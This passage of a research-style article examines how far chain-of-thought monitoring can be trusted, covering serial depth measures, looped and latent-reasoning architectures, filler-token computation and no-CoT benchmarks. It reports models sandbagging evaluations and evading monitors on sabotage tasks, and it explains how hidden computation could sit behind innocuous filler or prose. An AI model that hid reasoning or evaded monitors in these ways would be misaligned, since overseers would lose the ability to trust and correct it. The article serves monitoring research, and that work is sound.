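for 22 windowed layers, 4 full ones and the final output, where Brown-Cohen and colleagues had 4,490. The model is the same in both cases. Because so much depends on how hard someone looks for savings, Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's, with both worked out in the same way.

For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and a context of S tokens, they give the approximation

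NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With Gemma 3 1B's 26 layers, vectors of length 1,152 and 32,768 tokens, this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the detailed count.

### What NLS depth leaves out on purpose

A model's NLS depth doesn't change if reinforcement learning gradually turns its CoT into jargon that no person can follow, or if developers penalize long CoTs or train the CoT to look tidy. It also doesn't change if they teach the model to do several formerly written steps in one pass. Less of the reasoning then appears in the text, but the architecture allows no more hidden depth than before.

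Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately because they want a number that a developer can work out before training a model, when nobody can yet know how legible its CoT will be. They present it as a complement to direct tests of monitorability, which is how accurately an observer of the model's reasoning can predict a specified property of its behavior.

They considered a stricter rule under which text would count as a bottleneck only if the model behaved the same after a paraphraser reworded it. They rejected this rule for the main definition because developers can test it only after training, and even current models may not satisfy a strong version.

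Their discussion also shows two limits of paraphrasing. If the paraphraser acts only occasionally, a model can write a long stretch of coded reasoning and then state the result in plain words. Rewording destroys the coded steps but preserves their result, so the paraphraser has to act after every step or every few steps. Even frequent rewording could fail in principle, because a small translator model could turn arbitrary activations into sentences whose meaning survives rewording but is unrelated to the reasoning.

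### Slow growth in models with published weights

Sheffield and colleagues calculated NLS depth for a range of open-weight models and found that it closely follows the number of layers. NLS depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token, so a model needs about 16 times as many active parameters to be twice as deep. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers keep dividing it between model size and data as they have so far, depth would grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. None of the open-weight reasoning models has an NLS depth above 17,000. The researchers don't know the depths of closed models but would be surprised if any had more than twice that.

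Developers have instead increased total serial computation by letting models write longer chains of thought, which leaves opaque depth where it was.

Two models are well above the trend, for different reasons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs a 100-step normalization procedure twice in each of its 61 layers, which adds 12,200 steps. Each run handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't contain any reasoning worth monitoring. Sheffield and colleagues consider this result a flaw in their definition. Kimi-K3 uses a form of attention that maintains a running hidden state. Sheffield and colleagues regard its extra depth as a real but modest concern, smaller than if the same depth came from additional ordinary layers.

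### Architectures that bypass the written token

Depth grows much faster once a model can pass unreadable vectors from one step to the next. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the length of the vectors and T is the number of tokens. "One pass" means the depth of one forward pass. All entries are correct up to a constant factor.

| Architecture | What bypasses the text | Opaque serial depth |
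|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Nothing, beyond one pass | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | A hidden state passed from each position to the next | (L + T) × log D |
| Looped transformer | The output of a block of layers, fed back into the same block | One pass × number of loops, if the whole stack repeats |
| Continuous latent CoT | The final vector of each pass, used in place of a token | One pass × number of latent steps |
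| Full-bandwidth transformer | A vector passed along in parallel with the text | Roughly one pass × number of tokens |
| Memory that stores activations | Vectors kept from earlier sessions | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

**Recurrent networks.** A path through a recurrent network can go up through L layers and sideways through T positions. At 131,072 tokens, the sideways steps far outnumber the layers. Some recurrent designs are much shallower than this path suggests. Mamba normally updates its hidden state one token at a time, but a program can merge the updates in pairs, just as it can merge permutations. Since the definition of depth uses the shallowest circuit, Sheffield and colleagues count Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer.

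In COCONUT, Meta's design for continuous latent CoT, the model feeds its final vector directly back into the first layer instead of writing a token. A thousand such steps multiply the depth by 1,000, so for a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, the bound would rise from 11,662 to about 11.7 million. Paraphrasing and divergence penalties cannot act on those steps, because there is no text to reword and no token probability to compare.

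**Full-bandwidth transformers** are harder to recognize from their output because they pass a continuous vector from step to step while also writing ordinary text. The CoT can look normal while a long computation runs beside it. A paraphraser could change every sentence without preventing this hidden computation. If the system keeps the old vectors, the computation continues, and if it recomputes them from the reworded text, it does so with the same depth as before. A divergence penalty on the text wouldn't prevent it either.

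In abstract CoT, a model reasons in new tokens that have no connection to any language. Each token carries as little information as a word, but nobody can read it. Sheffield and colleagues therefore multiply the depth by the number of these tokens, as they do for COCONUT.

**Text diffusion.** A text diffusion model drafts a whole passage at once and revises it over several rounds. If only tokens pass between rounds, the model has low depth under both definitions. Its reasoning can still be hard to follow. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a draft changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7" with no explanation. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, also passes continuous vectors between rounds, so Sheffield and colleagues count it as deep.

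### How many loops are too many?

Looped transformers lie between the standard design and full recurrence. A stack of 60 layers that runs twice is about as deep as a stack of 120, and the model still writes a token after the second run. The worry is that developers can add loops more easily than layers.

The post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* compares two views on where the danger begins. Fabien Roger proposed that a model still relies mainly on text if no path of more than 100,000 serial operations bypasses readable words. He counted about 400 operations in one forward pass of GPT-3, so his limit would allow 250 loops. If we count as Brown-Cohen and colleagues do, Gemma 3 27B would exceed the same limit on its ninth forward pass. A threshold in serial operations is therefore of little use until people agree on how to count them.

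Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, thinks that limits of this size constrain very little. The circuit complexity experts he asked about this type of argument agreed that a bound on depth is useful only when it is very low. He wrote that a few hundred would be a "fake bound", and the post takes him to mean a few hundred layers rather than elementary operations.

Limiting the number of loops per token also doesn't necessarily limit the length of a hidden computation. *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (Baert, 2026) describes a looped model that saves memory by reusing places in its key–value cache. Suppose the model runs ten loops per token but can store the results of only five. Loop 6 then overwrites what loop 1 stored, so when the next token's loop 1 reads that place in the cache, it gets the result of the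 previous token's loop 6. Information has passed from a late loop to an early one without being written as text. Because this can happen again at every later token, the hidden path can grow with the length of the text, even though each token gets only ten loops.

### Astra's depth and its monitorability

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in Astra, its new flagship model. Several experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies adopting and extending the technique (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*).

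Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied in a post on X. He wrote that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's present frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". If he meant depth in the sense of opaque serial depth, this rules out a model that does hundreds of passes' worth of hidden computation before each token. It leaves several things open:

- **The baseline.** OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues think its later models may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models just before it. At the growth rate of open-weight models, even a doubling takes more than three years.
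- **The unit.** Baert points out that Pachocki did not specify whether the figure applies to one token or to a whole generated text. With a shared cache, the two could differ enormously.
- **The setting.** Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, noted that the statement would still be true if OpenAI could turn up the number of loops at will and had set it low for now.

On September 3, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no evidence of steganographic reasoning (reasoning hidden inside ordinary-looking text)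 and concluded that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also reported that Astra misbehaved less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, with about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior in a simulation of internal coding tasks.

Pachocki's statement is compatible with this report. Depth affects whether a model needs to write out its reasoning, but monitorability also depends on how inclined the model is to do so. The booking assistant, for example, didn't need much depth to leave out its preference for the more expensive ticket.

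The cause of the decrease is an open question. Sheffield and colleagues say the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. Pachocki wrote in the same post that CoT monitoring was becoming harder for reasons "not contingent on architecture changes". Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, points out that reusing layers adds hidden computation before each token without suppressing a CoT. The added computation may reduce the need for written steps, but a larger model would have the same effect. Guan, Wang and colleagues had already warned in the OpenAI paper *Monitoring Monitorability* that training procedures, data and scale might all affect monitorability.

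Shorter chains of thought can explain at most part of Astra's lower monitorability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are easier to monitor, so a model that solves problems in fewer words could score lower for that reason alone. But The Stack quotes Astra's system card as reporting significantly lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol "across most output token lengths", so the gap mostly remains when outputs of similar length are compared.

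If Astra works with different numbers of loops, OpenAI could test the effect of depth more directly by repeating the monitorability evaluations on the same weights at each setting. This would keep training and size constant. Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol can't separate the effect of depth from the effects of training and size.

Even an exact figure for depth would not directly show what a model can do, because the effect of depth depends on the task. Doubling the number of rounds would square the length of the list a model could handle in a task with a pairwise shortcut, such as composing permutations, but would only double the number of steps in repeated squaring, which has no known shortcut. In Baert's informal tests of mental arithmetic, Astra completed roughly three to four times as many steps as the next-best OpenAI model, although Baert suspects that statistical tricks inflated some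 of the original scores. Such measurements also go out of date as new models are released. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra had replaced the OpenAI model that Pachocki and the safety report described. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judged the new model to be "pretty misaligned".

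## 3SUM with dots: what content-free tokens add

Opaque serial depth doesn't measure how much a model can compute in parallel, which grows with the number of tokens, even meaningless ones. A model that writes a hundred dots (called filler tokens) before its answer gains a hundred positions at which to compute, but a reader learns nothing from them.

In early tests, models gained little from filler. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the CoT of a 175-billion-parameter model with strings of dots, ranging from nothing up to the length of the longest of 100 chains the model had written for the same question. The dots did not raise accuracy on any of the eight multiple-choice tasks. On two tasks, accuracy fell slightly as the strings got longer, perhaps because the model had seen nothing like these strings in training.

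Most of these eight tasks left little room for improvement. A real CoT raised accuracy by 15 percentage points on a set of algebra problems, but by less than 5 points on six other tasks, and it lowered accuracy on the eighth.

Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, also found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 when the models wrote unrelated text, such as the alphabet, before answering. But GPT-4 gained about 10 points on the word problems of GSM8K, and a second prompt format gave similar results. Sachan could not explain this gain, since word problems mostly need serial steps. Filler seemed more likely to help with finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, because a model could test many possible divisors at once, but GPT-4 showed no clear trend on that task.

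### Three numbers that add up to zero

These results left open whether transformers are unable to compute with filler or the models had never learned to. To find out, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman looked for a task too large for a model to answer directly but easy to split into parts it could do in parallel (*Let's Think Dot by Dot*, 2024).

Their main task, 3SUM, gives the model a list of entries with the same number of digits. The model has to decide whether the list contains three different entries that satisfy

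xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ = 0 (mod 10),

where each digit is added separately and only the last digit of each sum counts. For example, 73 + 27 gives 90, because 7 + 2 is 9 and 3 + 7 is 10, which leaves 0.

Take the list A = 01, B = 10, C = 73, D = 27. One can check it by adding up every pair and looking for the entry that would bring the sum to 00:

| Pair | Sum | Entry needed | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
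| A + B | 11 | 99 | no |
| A + C | 74 | 36 | no |
| A + D | 28 | 82 | no |
| B + C | 83 | 27 | yes, D |
| B + D | 37 | 73 | yes, C |
| C + D | 90 | 10 | yes, B |

The answer is "True", because B, C and D add up to 00. No row depends on any other row, so six workers could fill in the table at the same time.

A transformer can process each row at a separate dot. In one layer, the first dot attends to A and B and stores their sum in its residual stream, the second does the same for A and C, and so on. In the next layer, each dot attends to the list to check whether it contains the entry needed for a match. The position that produces the answer then attends to all the dots and outputs "True" if there is a match at any of them. The text still reads "01 10 73 27 . . . . . . True", and the six sums exist only as activations.

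Without the dots, the model has too few positions for this method. Attention compares positions in pairs, so a layer makes at most 144 comparisons on a list of 12 entries, but the list contains 220 possible triples. Adding a dot for each of the 66 pairs and comparing it with the 10 remaining entries gives 660 comparisons. These cover every triple three times, which is why B, C and D appear in three rows of the table. Pfau and colleagues present this counting argument as a rule of thumb, not a proof.

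### Results of a 34-million-parameter model

Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer, 34-million-parameter version of Meta's Llama from scratch on 10 million examples. For the filler condition, half of the examples contained dots and half contained a written chain that listed the pair sums in a fixed order. They trained separate models to answer immediately and gave them five times as many training steps.

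With three-digit entries, the models with and without dots both learned to solve lists of six. At 12 entries, the model with dots was right 100% of the time and the model without them 66%, which Pfau and colleagues describe as near random. Adding digits had a similar effect to lengthening the list. With only eight entries, a gap appeared once each entry had six digits.

The second task, 2SUM-Transform, asks for the number of pairs in a list that add up to zero. A model could do this in one forward pass, so Pfau and colleagues disguised the list by shifting every digit by some amount. Only the last token of the input reveals which of ten sets of shifts they used, so the model can't start adding while it reads the list. Without filler, the model then has only one position left for the computation, the one that must produce the answer. The filler was the disguised list repeated with a dot after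 each entry, which added two positions per entry but no new information.

| Condition | Best accuracy in five runs |
|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 95.1% |
| Filler | 93.6% |
| Neither | 78.7% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 63% |

Filler tokens improved performance by about 90% as much as a real chain of thought did. The same situation arises whenever a user pastes a long document and puts the question at the end.

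The 3SUM result shows that a transformer can do useful computation at meaningless tokens. It is weaker evidence that a model without them could never solve the task. Pfau and colleagues mention a theoretical estimate that a transformer with 10 million parameters could handle lists of up to 10,000 entries. They consider this unrealistic because it ignores how hard the solution is to learn. Without dots, their larger model failed at 12 entries. The dots may have made the solution easier to learn rather than making it possible.

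The setup also made the task easier than it would be in ordinary text, because the model received each entry as a single vector that included its position in the list. Pfau and colleagues estimate that if each digit were a separate token, lists of three-digit entries would have to be about 2.4 times as long to produce the same gap.

### Locating the computation at the dots

Pfau and colleagues tested whether the model computes anything at the dots, since better answers alone don't prove that it does. They took a model trained on lists of 14 entries with 184 dots and froze every layer except the last attention layer. They then retrained that layer to give the answer from only some of the dots, varying how many it could use.

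Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots available and reached 98% with 60% of them. That fits the method described above. A list of 14 has 91 pairs, so the model had about two dots per pair and needed only about half of them.

But the retrained layer might have solved the problem itself, using the dots only as extra room for computation. As a control, Pfau and colleagues repeated the test with a model trained on an easier version with ten one-digit entries, which a model can solve without filler. The retrained layer then reached 100% accuracy with 2% of the dots, the smallest share they tried. It therefore depended on the dots only when the task was too hard to solve without them.

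The test shows that the frozen layers had put information about the answer at the dots, but it doesn't show which sum was at which dot. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) cites later work in which Aryasomayajula Ram Bharadwaj recovered the hidden tokens from a model's intermediate layers. Recovering them requires access to activations, which text-level methods don't have.

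### Why written reasoning did not teach the model to use dots

The written chains in the training data were essential. When Pfau and colleagues trained three models on dots alone, with lists of 14 entries, all three stayed at about 71%, which the researchers describe as no better than answering immediately.

The reason is probably the lack of guidance during training. A written chain provides a correct target at every step, so training can adjust the model for each pair sum separately. With dots alone, the only informative target is the final "True" or "False", and the model has to learn the whole procedure from that.

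The chains also had to be of the right kind. Pfau and colleagues wrote a second set that solved 3SUM more as a person might, checking the first digits, and the others only if the first added up to zero. For the list A = 15, B = 75, C = 22, D = 13, such a chain starts with A, B and C, because 1 + 7 + 2 leaves 0. Their second digits leave 2, so it moves on to B, C and D, which add up to zero in both digits. It leaves out the second digits of the other two triples.

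Pfau and colleagues call this an instance-adaptive chain, in which each step depends on the result of the one before. They trained nine models on a mixture of such chains and dots, and eight did no better with dots than models that answered immediately. The ninth scored above 95% on lists of ten, but it still reached 93% with a tenth of its dots, so it was hardly using them.

A model that has learned the adaptive method reads each result back from the text before deciding what to check next. When dots replace the text, it has nothing to read back. To use the dots, it would have to switch to the fixed table of pairs, a method that doesn't appear in its training data. Pfau and colleagues point out that most human reasoning is adaptive in this way, so models may not learn to compute at filler tokens well from ordinary text.

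London and Kanade found the same difficulty with parity, or whether a string contains an odd number of ones. A model can solve it in parallel by computing at one filler token whether there is at least one 1, at another whether there are at least two, and so on. For 10110 the results are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and alternately adding and subtracting them gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the number of ones is odd. When London and Kanade trained two-layer transformers on only the final answer, none did better than chance at any length, with or without filler.

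The next experiments added intermediate targets. Models with filler were trained to produce the threshold results at the extra tokens, and they learned the task. Ordinary models without filler received a different hint, the running parity at each position, because only their last position can see the whole string. They did no better than chance by a length of 100 bits, but part of the gap may come from the different hints. A fairer comparison is with models that could see the whole string from every position and received the same hints as the filler models. These were almost perfect up to about 200 bits, and the models with filler did better still.

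Imitating another model's filler doesn't seem to help either. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on filler written by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that does benefit from it. Qwen3 learned to reproduce the filler and became more accurate, but it was just as accurate when it left the filler out. The useful computation happens in Opus 4.5's activations, and the filler contains none of it for another model to copy.

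Even so, *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that several recent large models benefit from filler tokens without special training to use them.

### How much padding adds in theory

Theorists usually call filler "padding" or "pause tokens" and study amounts that grow polynomially with the input. A model with any polynomial amount of padding stays inside TC0, the class of problems that polynomial-size, constant-depth circuits with majority gates can solve. Pfau and colleagues explain that padding makes the model's equivalent circuit wider but not deeper, and that the circuit's size stays polynomial because a polynomial of a polynomial is still a polynomial.

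They could not say whether padded transformers can solve every problem in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that padded transformers can. Their proof assumes a slightly idealized model in which each attention head averages over the positions with the highest score.

The proof uses the fact that every problem in TC0 (in a version that rules out arbitrary solutions for each input length) can be written as a logical formula. The formula's variables stand for positions in the input, and it combines conditions such as "there is a position i" or "for most pairs of positions i and j". The formula for 3SUM has three variables, i, j and k. A list of 12 entries allows 12³ = 1,728 ways to assign positions to them, and the construction provides one padding token for each. The token for (2, 3, 4) checks whether the second, third and fourth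 entries add up to zero.

The layers then evaluate the formula from the inside out. To check whether "there is a k" holds, a token attends to all tokens with the same i and j and computes the share of them that meet the condition. If the share is above zero, such a k exists. Each level of nesting takes one layer, while the number of padding tokens the model needs depends on the number of variables. In their solution, Pfau and colleagues need only roughly n² dots instead of n³, because each dot uses attention to search the list for the third entry.

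This does not prove that padding is necessary, since a model without it might solve the same problems some other way. London and Kanade proved that padding is necessary for models that store each number with a fixed number of bits. With polynomial padding, these models can solve exactly the problems in AC0, the class of constant-depth circuits without majority gates. Without padding, a circuit of some fixed polynomial size, say n⁵, can reproduce everything the model does. For any fixed power, AC0 contains problems that need larger circuits, so the unpadded model cannot solve them all. The proof does not rely on any unproven conjecture, but it allows a separately designed model for each input length.

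London and Kanade also show that padding lets models with about log n bits per number compute everything in TC0. They could not prove that the same models can't do this without padding, because known lower bounds on the size of TC0 circuits are too weak. This case is more relevant in practice if Li and colleagues are right that 16-bit models behave more like models with log n bits at realistic lengths.

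Results like these often depend on details of the idealized transformer. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, tested which details matter and found that padded models are surprisingly insensitive to most of them. Standard attention, which gives every position some weight, is as powerful as the idealized kind. Longer vectors make no difference once each position has enough bits to store its own number in the sequence, which means 10 bits for 1,024 positions. Two things do matter:

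- **Precision.** A model with a fixed number of bits per number can't get beyond AC0, however long its vectors are. With log n bits it reaches TC0, and further bits add nothing.
- **Depth.** Models whose number of layers, or number of passes through the same layers, grows with the input can solve problems that no constant-depth circuit is known to solve.

Svete and colleagues conjecture that realistic models without padding can't solve every problem in AC0 or TC0, with the class depending on the models' precision. Their results assume fixed-point arithmetic, and they warn that the upper limits may not carry over to the floating-point numbers that real models use. They also make no claim about what models can learn through training. The theory doesn't give the smallest number of dots that a particular problem needs, which would be useful to know when a real model has written 50 of them.

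### Dots add width, not depth

London and Kanade's construction shows most clearly how a dot differs from a written step. It uses one pause token for each gate and wire of a circuit, and two transformer layers for each circuit layer. A circuit with ten layers and a million gates would need more than a million dots but only 20 transformer layers. A circuit with a thousand layers would need 2,000 transformer layers, and adding more dots would not reduce that number.

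In Li and colleagues' construction for CoT, the model also writes one token per gate, but each token returns the gate's result to the bottom layer, so a few layers are enough for a circuit of any depth. A dot is the same token whatever the model has just computed, so it returns no result, and one could put all the dots in the prompt in advance and process them in a single pass. If the model decides when to stop writing dots, however, their number can carry a little information. As Sachan notes, dots placed before the question don't help the model work on it, because those positions cannot attend to the question.

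London and Kanade also prove that dots can't replace missing layers, at least for models with a fixed number of bits of precision. For any number of layers, some larger number lets padded models solve problems that the shallower models can't solve with any polynomial amount of padding. This follows from Johan Håstad's 1986 theorem about the depth of AC0 circuits.

Dots add very little depth in a real model. For Gemma 3 27B, padding a prompt of 1,024 tokens to the longest context would raise the bound on opaque serial depth by only about 1%. Adding a thousand dots would therefore barely help the model square a number a thousand times in a row.

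Padding and loops complement each other, however, because loops add the depth that padding lacks. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a padded transformer with a number of loops proportional to log n can decide whether a path connects two points in a network, and can compose any number of permutations. Even if the number of loops grows as fast as any fixed power of log n, padded transformers can only solve problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. Most theorists believe this class is smaller than P, the class of problems that transformers can solve with a CoT of polynomial length.

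### What the limit means for overseers

London and Kanade think the risk that models will use pause tokens for deceptive reasoning is limited, because such tokens help only with a restricted class of problems and because models learn from text whose reasoning is mostly sequential. The first argument is somewhat reassuring about long plans in which every step depends on the one before, but much less so about choices among many options, which are mostly parallel work. If the booking assistant had to compare 50 tickets by the commission each one pays, a few dozen extra positions might be useful, and the comparison would need very little depth. The second argument is somewhat weaker now that large models benefit from filler without special training.

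The filler can also look innocuous. Pfau and colleagues used dots as the simplest case and note that a model could instead use "Lorem ipsum" text or repeat the question, as long as producing those tokens takes little computation. A polite paragraph restating the customer's request might also work.

This paragraph has no information hidden in its wording for a paraphraser to remove, and a reworded version would provide about as many token positions. Pfau and colleagues did not test rewording, and a model trained on one fixed arrangement of dots might well fail if the arrangement changed. But a model that can compute alongside ordinary prose would probably lose little unless the paraphraser also made the text much shorter. A divergence penalty would discourage long rows of dots if the reference model rarely writes them, but not a paragraph that the reference model would have written anyway.

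Replacing a model's CoT with dots, as Lanham and colleagues did, is a more direct test. If the model still answers correctly with dots but not when it must answer immediately, it needs the extra positions but not the words. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the model may have needed the content of its reasoning, or it may be able to compute alongside ordinary sentences but not dots, which it has rarely seen.

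## Recent large models answering without written reasoning

Experimenters can also make a model answer immediately, without written reasoning. If it still gets a problem right, it did not need a CoT for that problem, even if it usually writes one. No-CoT accuracy therefore complements opaque serial depth, which is an upper bound on what an architecture could do between two written tokens, by giving a lower bound on what a trained model can already do there. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have the necessary depth but not have been trained to use it.

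### Stopping a model from writing

Developers train chat models to explain themselves, so telling a model to answer immediately often fails. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, by Vatsal Baherwani, Tom Goldstein and Ashwinee Panda, uses a stricter setup. The researchers instruct the model to reply with only a number and show it ten examples, each consisting of a question and its answer. They also prefill the reply, which means they write its beginning ("Answer:") so that the first token the model produces is already part of the answer.

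Without prefilling, the results can overstate how accurate a model is without written reasoning. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write counting numbers before answering an arithmetic problem, it wrote out its reasoning in about 60% of replies. They discarded those replies, and the model got 67% of the remaining problems right, but these were probably easier. With prefilling, it almost never wrote out its reasoning, and its accuracy was 57%.

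Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 do not allow prefilling. Opus 4.6 reasoned openly in about 90% of its replies, so its apparent 30-point gain from filler on arithmetic is based on the remaining 10%. GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% on the same problems without filler, compared with 46% for Opus 4.5. This may be a real jump in ability, but OpenAI's interface doesn't allow the control needed to confirm it.

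Switching off a model's thinking mode does not guarantee an answer without written reasoning either. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) compared models from several companies with this mode off or at its minimum. The models still wrote text relevant to the question before answering, most often on open-ended questions, less often on multiple-choice questions, and least often on true-or-false questions. Gemini never gave only the answer. A study that relies on this setting alone will therefore overestimate how much a model can do without written reasoning.

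### A time horizon for mental mathematics

Ryan Greenblatt published three studies of no-CoT ability around the turn of 2026. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* expresses the ability as a length of time, using a method from METR, an organization that tests AI models. Each problem gets an estimate t of how long a person would need to solve it. A curve of the following kind then describes the model's chance of being right:

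P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β (log₂ h − log₂ t))).

The fit determines the slope β and the horizon h. The model has a 50% chance of solving a problem that takes a person exactly h minutes, because the exponent is then zero. If β were 1, its chance of solving a problem twice as long would be 27%.

For Claude Opus 4.5, Greenblatt found a horizon of about 3.5 minutes on a set of mostly easy competition problems. The model had to answer immediately, but the prompt repeated the problem five times, which helps. He also estimated that the horizon of Anthropic's best models had doubled about every nine months.

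Anthropic obtained similar figures in its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), using Greenblatt's problems and his difficulty estimates. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both had horizons of about 3.3 minutes with five repeats and 2.4 minutes without repeats. If the nine-month trend had continued, the best Anthropic model a year after Opus 4.5 would have a horizon of about nine minutes, but this is an extrapolation from older models.

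The human times are the weakest part of the method. Greenblatt used estimates from Opus 4.5, with its reasoning switched on, of how long a typical participant in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, would take on each problem. He did not time anyone. If every estimate were twice the true time, the real horizon would be 1.75 minutes, but the doubling time would not change. An error that grew with difficulty would distort both the horizon and the doubling time. Anthropic's matching result doesn't test the estimates, because Anthropic used the same ones.

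The minutes a person needs for a problem also don't convert into a number of serial steps. A person solving a three-minute problem spends much of that time reading, copying numbers and multiplying, and a model may do some of that in parallel or have memorized the results. It may also have memorized the whole solution. Opus 4.6 scored high on the 2025 AIME without a CoT, although most of those problems take experienced people at least ten minutes. Anthropic attributes the score to leaked benchmark problems rather than strong hidden reasoning, and says Greenblatt's set avoided that contamination.

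Anthropic wrote in an April 2026 risk update that Claude Mythos Preview's mathematics horizon was much higher with a CoT than without one, but did not publish the two figures.

### Chaining facts without writing them down

Answering "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" takes two serial steps. The model has to retrieve Tesla's age at death, 86, before it can look up element 86, which is radon. Researchers call this a two-hop question.

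Language models have long been poor at such questions even when they have learned both facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes earlier work on models' internals, which found that they often retrieved the intermediate fact correctly but did not use it in higher layers. The token bottleneck may be one reason. If "86" emerges in a higher layer than the one that looks up elements, the model can't use it in the lookup unless it writes the number down.

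In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning ...*, Greenblatt found that newer models do much better, though not reliably:

| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were measured with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. Without the filler, Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of the two-hop questions and 18% of the three-hop questions correctly. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. Newer models did not always do better, since Opus 4 outperformed Opus 4.5.

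Scale seems to matter more than having enough layers for two lookups. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, said that three others were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked when one of those others was born. No model reliably beat the 33.3% accuracy expected from guessing. The prompt contained every fact needed, so the models did not have to recall anything from training. Recurrent and mixed designs also failed, and models failed on other wordings and other kinds of two-hop question.

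These 8-billion-parameter models could not manage two steps without written reasoning, but Gemini 3 Pro managed three about a third of the time. An overseer should therefore not assume that a model needs written reasoning for any task of two or more steps.

### Filler and repetition

*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance* tests again whether filler helps, a question that the early tests with dots seemed to have settled. On the competition problems, filler made of counting numbers raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%, as did repeating the problem. Repetition was more reliable than filler for weaker models. The oldest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024. This fits the 2023 results of Lanham and colleagues and Sachan, who found no benefit in most of the models they tested.

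Repeating the prompt can help for a reason unrelated to extra computation. A word can attend only to the words before it, but in a second copy of the prompt every word can attend to the whole first copy. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested seven models on ten benchmark settings with reasoning switched off. Repeating the prompt once gave a significant gain in 47 of the 70 combinations and a significant loss in none. The largest gains came on tasks that depend on rereading. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97% on naming the 25th person in a list of 50.

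The same team also padded the prompts with periods to match the length of the repeated version, but this did not help. So for these models, tested in early 2025, the benefit came from repeating the prompt rather than from the additional positions. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition made no significant difference in 22 of 28 tests. Leviathan and colleagues had expected this, because a written CoT often begins by restating the question.

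Opus 4.5 is a different case, since counting numbers helped it as much as repeating the problem did, even though they contain nothing to reread. If rereading itself helped, repetition should have helped more. But competition problems are short, so rereading them may add little.

### Thirteen models and seventeen kinds of filler

Baherwani and colleagues compared 17 kinds of filler, including prime numbers, names of animals, US states, "lorem ipsum" text, rows of dots and the word "pause". Each filler was identical for every question, so it could not carry information about any particular problem. The tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers, working out expressions like ((1 + 3) − (15 mod 7)) × 2 but with five to seven nested operations, and counting the variables in a piece of code.

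Many models gained, by up to 13 percentage points. The table gives results with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler, for seven of the 13 models:

| Model | Nested arithmetic, without filler | Change | Multiplication, without filler | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | +11.2 | 71.8% | +10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | +10.7 | 96.0% | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | +8.7 | 61.0% | +4.8 |
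| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | −1.8 | 70.6% | +7.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | +0.6 | 77.0% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | −1.3 | 69.6% | −0.4 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | +1.5 | 42.2% | −3.0 |

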